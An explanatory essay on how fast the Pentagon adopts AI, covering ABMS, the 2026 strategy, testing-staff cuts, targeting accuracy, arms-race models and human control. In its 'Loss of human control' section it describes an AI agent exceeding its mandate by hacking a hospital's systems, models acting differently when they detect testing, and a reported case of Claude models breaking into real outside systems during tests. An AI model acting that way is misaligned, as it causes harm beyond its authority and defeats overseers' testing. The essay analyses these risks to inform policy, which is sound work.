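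A good trial can show that a tool works and that users want it, but for the tool to be adopted, somebody still has to pay for it every year, secure it, connect it to older equipment and train people on it. Cropsey worried about dropping new technology on units that would ask, "What is this? How do I use this?" Dunlap knew about the funding problem, which he called the valley of death in his memo, but the on-ramps gave him no power to solve it.

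ABMS has since become more conventional but has kept its short cycles. By August 2025 GAO had marked all four of its 2020 recommendations as implemented. The Air Force had assessed the critical technologies and estimated the costs of its current projects. Officials said they would keep the programme affordable by funding only the work that fitted each year's budget, and would change priorities when users asked. That limits spending but doesn't give Congress an estimate of what the whole network will eventually cost.

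ABMS is no longer short of money. The Air Force requested more than $1 billion for it in fiscal 2026, nearly twice the previous year's request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Big IT Programs Need ‘Course Correction,’ General Says*. Even so, Cropsey said the command-and-control portfolio had a record of "too much talk and not enough action". User trials have also returned. In May 2026, the ABMS team ran an experiment to test companies' AI tools for managing battles, ExecutiveGov reports.

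### The acquisition reform of November 2025

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced an Acquisition Transformation Strategy that shares several of Dunlap's aims. It favours commercial products and open technical standards, and makes speed of delivery the main measure of success. It creates portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee a group of related programmes and have more freedom to move money among them. Dunlap lacked that power at ABMS. If the new executives have it in practice, they could buy a product that did well in a trial without waiting for a separate programme to find the funds, although Congress still decides how much flexibility the budget allows.

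The reform also changes testing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes plans to remove the barriers between tests by contractors, developers and military users, and to collect data from early versions already in service. This is close to Dunlap's wish to involve users from the start. DOT&E also wants to keep rigorous statistics and study how much work and frustration new systems cause their operators, subjects on which Dunlap has said little.

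There is no evidence that Dunlap caused any of this. Many of the ideas predate his memo, and parts of the Pentagon were using them before the announcement. For instance, in April 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cloud-Based Command and Control* noted that Cropsey was already working under the faster rules for buying software that Hegseth had promoted.

There is also little sign yet that the reform has worked. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* (2026) noted that the rise in average delivery times GAO found that year came despite frequent promises of speed. But most of the programmes in that average began long before the reform, so the figure is not a fair test of the new system. A better early test will be whether products that succeed in trials now reach ordinary units in less than the four years the air defence sectors waited.

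## What the case for speed leaves out, according to those who urge caution

Dunlap never weighed the danger of delay against the dangers of AI itself, but the Pentagon has since done so in an official order. People who urge caution mostly accept his complaints about acquisition, but they worry that a military in a hurry may rely on systems that don't work, push its rivals into cutting safety work, or lose control of what it has deployed.

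### How official policy weighs the risks

Pete Hegseth issued the order, an AI strategy for the Department of War, on 9 January 2026. In it he asks senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He gives no estimate of either risk and doesn't define alignment. In AI research the term means that a system behaves as its designers intend, but the sentence comes in a passage about learning speed, so he could conceivably have meant agreement between offices. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes the term to be about AI systems, and reports that the Navy has copied the trade-off into its own strategy.

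Much of the strategy could have come from Dunlap's memo, including the small teams, the open technical standards and the field experiments with feedback in days. But Hegseth goes further. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to be removed, along with contracting and hiring, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He orders officials to measure how fast AI systems are deployed, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but doesn't mention measuring how often the systems are wrong.

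Some adoption has been very fast. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, is more balanced on paper because it formally requires both speed and assurance. Trump orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but he also requires every system they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerable means that people can shape the system's internal behaviour towards the objectives they give it, and controllable means that they can monitor and correct it. These definitions come close to what researchers mean by alignment and control.

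The Pentagon has not decided whether the 30-day target or testing takes priority when the two conflict. If testers need 60 days to evaluate a new model, an officer could cite official policy either for meeting the target or for waiting for the evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from governance first to adoption first, which suggests that many officers will read it that way.

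### Unreliable systems

Assurance depends on having enough people to test systems, and Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon has too few. Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E, the independent testing office, roughly in half in May 2025, and DOT&E has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The office responsible for AI governance began building clearer test procedures in spring 2026 and then lost staff too. Meanwhile, the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models for the most secret networks rose from one to eight. Trump's memorandum requires intelligence and defence officials to write standard test methods, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it provides no money for assurance and puts no office in charge of it.

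Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. It had also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating the strategy's main AI projects, so weakening the checks had not made everything faster.

There is little public evidence on accuracy. In 2024 tests by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven has changed a lot since then and may now be better than the analysts, but there is no newer public figure. The tests also measured the software alone, whereas in practice people are supposed to check its suggestions.

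That check takes time. If Maven produces 5,000 targets in a day and an analyst spends ten minutes checking each, the review takes about 830 hours, or more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A smaller team would have to review fewer targets a day or spend less time on each. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at about 10%, and reviewers reportedly spent around 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

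AI's role in the worst known case from the 2026 war with Iran is less clear. An American strike hit a school in Minab and killed 156 people, 120 of them children, by Kane and Chaudhry's count. They write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

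If stale data was the cause, Minab partly supports the case made by Dunlap, who spent three years trying to connect military databases. But a faster system using the same stale data would reach the same wrong answer sooner and leave people less time to notice the error.

#### Why safety and speed may go together

Several people who take these risks seriously still want faster adoption. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who praised Dunlap when he left, argues in *AI Is Already at War* (2023) that the Pentagon should speed up its adoption of "responsible AI" because China could otherwise gain a much more powerful military. She wants many of the same reforms as Dunlap, including flexible budgets and user feedback during development. Unlike him, she also asks for more testing staff, more spending on safety research and more openness from suppliers about their training data.

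Flournoy's best argument is that safeguards make adoption last. If an AI system causes a disaster on the battlefield, troops will stop trusting such systems and politicians may ban them. Better test evidence is one of the few things that might have reassured the warship captain who put off an AI update in 2024. Flournoy had advised one military AI company and was still advising another when she wrote this, so she too stood to gain if the military bought AI faster.

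Plumb and Horowitz (2025), both former Pentagon officials, go further in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. They call the opposition between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". Their example is the Pentagon-wide effort to link command centres, in which users worked directly alongside engineers. They say it produced a usable first version in 18 months and spread around the world six months later. Plumb ran the office that led this work, so she is partly judging her own record.

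They wrote five months before Hegseth's strategy and assumed the existing safeguards would stay in place. Speed and safety can coexist, but they will conflict if the Pentagon sets a 30-day deadline and halves its independent testing staff.

The best historical evidence that slow acquisition can itself be dangerous comes from Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied how software contributed to three military accidents and one success:

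- **USS Vincennes, 1988.** The American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew reported that the plane was descending when it was climbing. An engineer had argued in the 1970s that the display should show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the finished system left crews to work this out themselves.
- **Patriot missiles, 2003.** Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen, and locked on to a third. Operators already knew that the system had trouble telling friends from enemies.
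- **USS John S. McCain, 2017.** The destroyer hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died. Its designers had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's own experts on how people use machines.
- **The Kabul evacuation, 2021.** Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works closely with users, repaired its overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours.

Ding blames a rigid development sequence in which users see the product only at the end, when changing it is too expensive. Dunlap makes a very similar complaint about buyers who had never met a user. Ding's criticism also means that the familiar process, with its requirements and reviews, is not necessarily the safe one.

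The fault Ding describes is late feedback, and a military that adopts AI quickly can make the same mistake. Kane and Chaudhry draw the opposite lesson from the Patriot case, warning against fielding automation before anyone understands how it fails. Both readings fit the facts. Testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, but the Army fielded it without fixing the problem or training operators to expect it. Neither testing nor speed would have saved the airmen unless someone had the power to act on a bad result. Ding's positive example also involved low stakes, since a failure at Kabul would most likely have left a plane without fuel support. He doubts that continuous updates suit the control of nuclear weapons.

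Before software can run on a military network, officials must certify that it won't endanger the network, a process that can take 12 to 18 months. Kane and Chaudhry sensibly suggest giving fast-changing models provisional approval and monitoring them afterwards, without relaxing the separate test of whether a model does what its supplier claims. This could remove much of the delay Dunlap complains about.

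### Race dynamics

A military that wants to test carefully may feel that it can't while a rival is catching up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, where several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

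The teams also care who wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind losing to a rival that wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers that loss as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by only 0.1 and would like a safety level of 0.6. The follower could then win by choosing a level just under 0.5, which is worth about 0.5 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So the follower cuts safety, and the leader has to respond. The leader is secure only once it has lowered its safety level to 0.2, because the follower would then have to go down to 0.1 to win, which is worth no more than losing (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).

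In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Still, the pattern supports caution, because a close race is very dangerous, as well as the case for putting America well ahead, because a large lead lets the leader be careful. Reducing enmity also lowers the danger, even if the lead stays small.

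How a country gets its lead matters to Dunlap's argument. If the Pentagon removes a pointless form, it gains speed without giving up any safety, and nothing in the model counts against that. If it skips a test, it gives up some safety to stay ahead, and its rival may do the same. The model also treats American and Chinese leads alike. A secure Chinese lead would lower the risk of disaster just as much as a secure American one, though Americans would much prefer their own.

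The model fits military adoption rather loosely, because it has a single finish line and a single winner. Armies adopt many AI tools over many years, and a bad one may hurt only the side that uses it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, and that countries were competing to adopt a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than like missiles. Dunlap's view of the contest is close to this, but Scharre also warned that militaries which believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing. That belief is now official, since Hegseth's strategy calls the contest both a "race" and an "arms race".

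Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, has argued for both caution and urgency. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), he warned that technological superiority is not the same as security. He expected complex new systems to cause accidents and unexpected effects, and thought the United States would sometimes lose control of what it had made. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, he urged the government to move much faster, because AI was about to transform attacks on computer networks and the defences against them.

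These positions are compatible. If an enemy's AI can find flaws in American software within hours, the United States also loses control by waiting. It's less clear that the same urgency applies to an AI that recommends targets. Danzig's earlier warning still applies to the defensive systems he now wants.

### Loss of human control

Dunlap's method depends on users noticing failures in quick trials, which works well for a confusing display or a missed radar track.

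Misalignment can defeat this method because a misaligned system may appear to work. For example, a commander might tell an AI agent to stop an attack on a military network, and the agent might break into a hospital's computers in another country to cut off the attacker. The commander is pleased that the attack has stopped, and nobody files a complaint. A capable system may also behave well in a trial because it detects that it is being tested, then behave differently in a war. More training can sometimes correct a misaligned model, but only if somebody has noticed the problem, and poorly chosen training may teach the model to hide the behaviour instead. A new version can also bring new faults, so a military that replaces its models every month has to keep repeating its checks.

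This has already happened on a small scale. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its Claude models were misaligned in four cases where they broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that they were not.

A similar mistake between two nuclear powers could look like an act of war. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, an American and a Chinese expert each propose limits. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban AI from deciding on its own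 to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries mean the same thing by it.

Chinese officials may not respond on the hotline fast enough to contain automated cyberattacks, which could escalate in minutes. They didn't answer American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023, and one China specialist says they may need days to agree on a response.

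At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither comes with enforcement or verification, and compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the rule as covering "major" military operations, so it could still allow a small automated clash to grow into a large one, and it would also allow a human to approve a strike after 20 seconds.

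Such limits need not slow adoption much. Neither the United States nor China gains from an AI agent accidentally attacking a nuclear command system. If the United States promised to prevent such attacks, the Pentagon would give up little of what Dunlap asked for.

### Where Dunlap and these authors disagree

Those who urge caution mostly agree with Dunlap on acquisition. Flournoy, Ding, and Plumb and Horowitz all want users involved early, as he does, and Kane and Chaudhry say many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have been removed long ago.

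Dunlap left much of the judgement about whether a product was ready to the users who ran his ABMS trials. Kane and Chaudhry, by contrast, want independent testers to be able to keep a model out of a targeting cell even when its users want it. Users are good judges of whether a tool is helpful, but they may miss its errors, especially when its answers are fluent and they are short of time.

Dunlap and Danzig also differ in emphasis. Dunlap treats a technological edge as what keeps the country safe, while Danzig thought in 2018 that pursuing one created its own dangers, which a bigger lead would not remove.

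Dunlap was worried that equipment would arrive too late, while those who warn about arms races and misalignment are worried about what some of it might do after it arrives. Nothing he is known to have said commits him to Hegseth's judgement that delay is worse than imperfect alignment.
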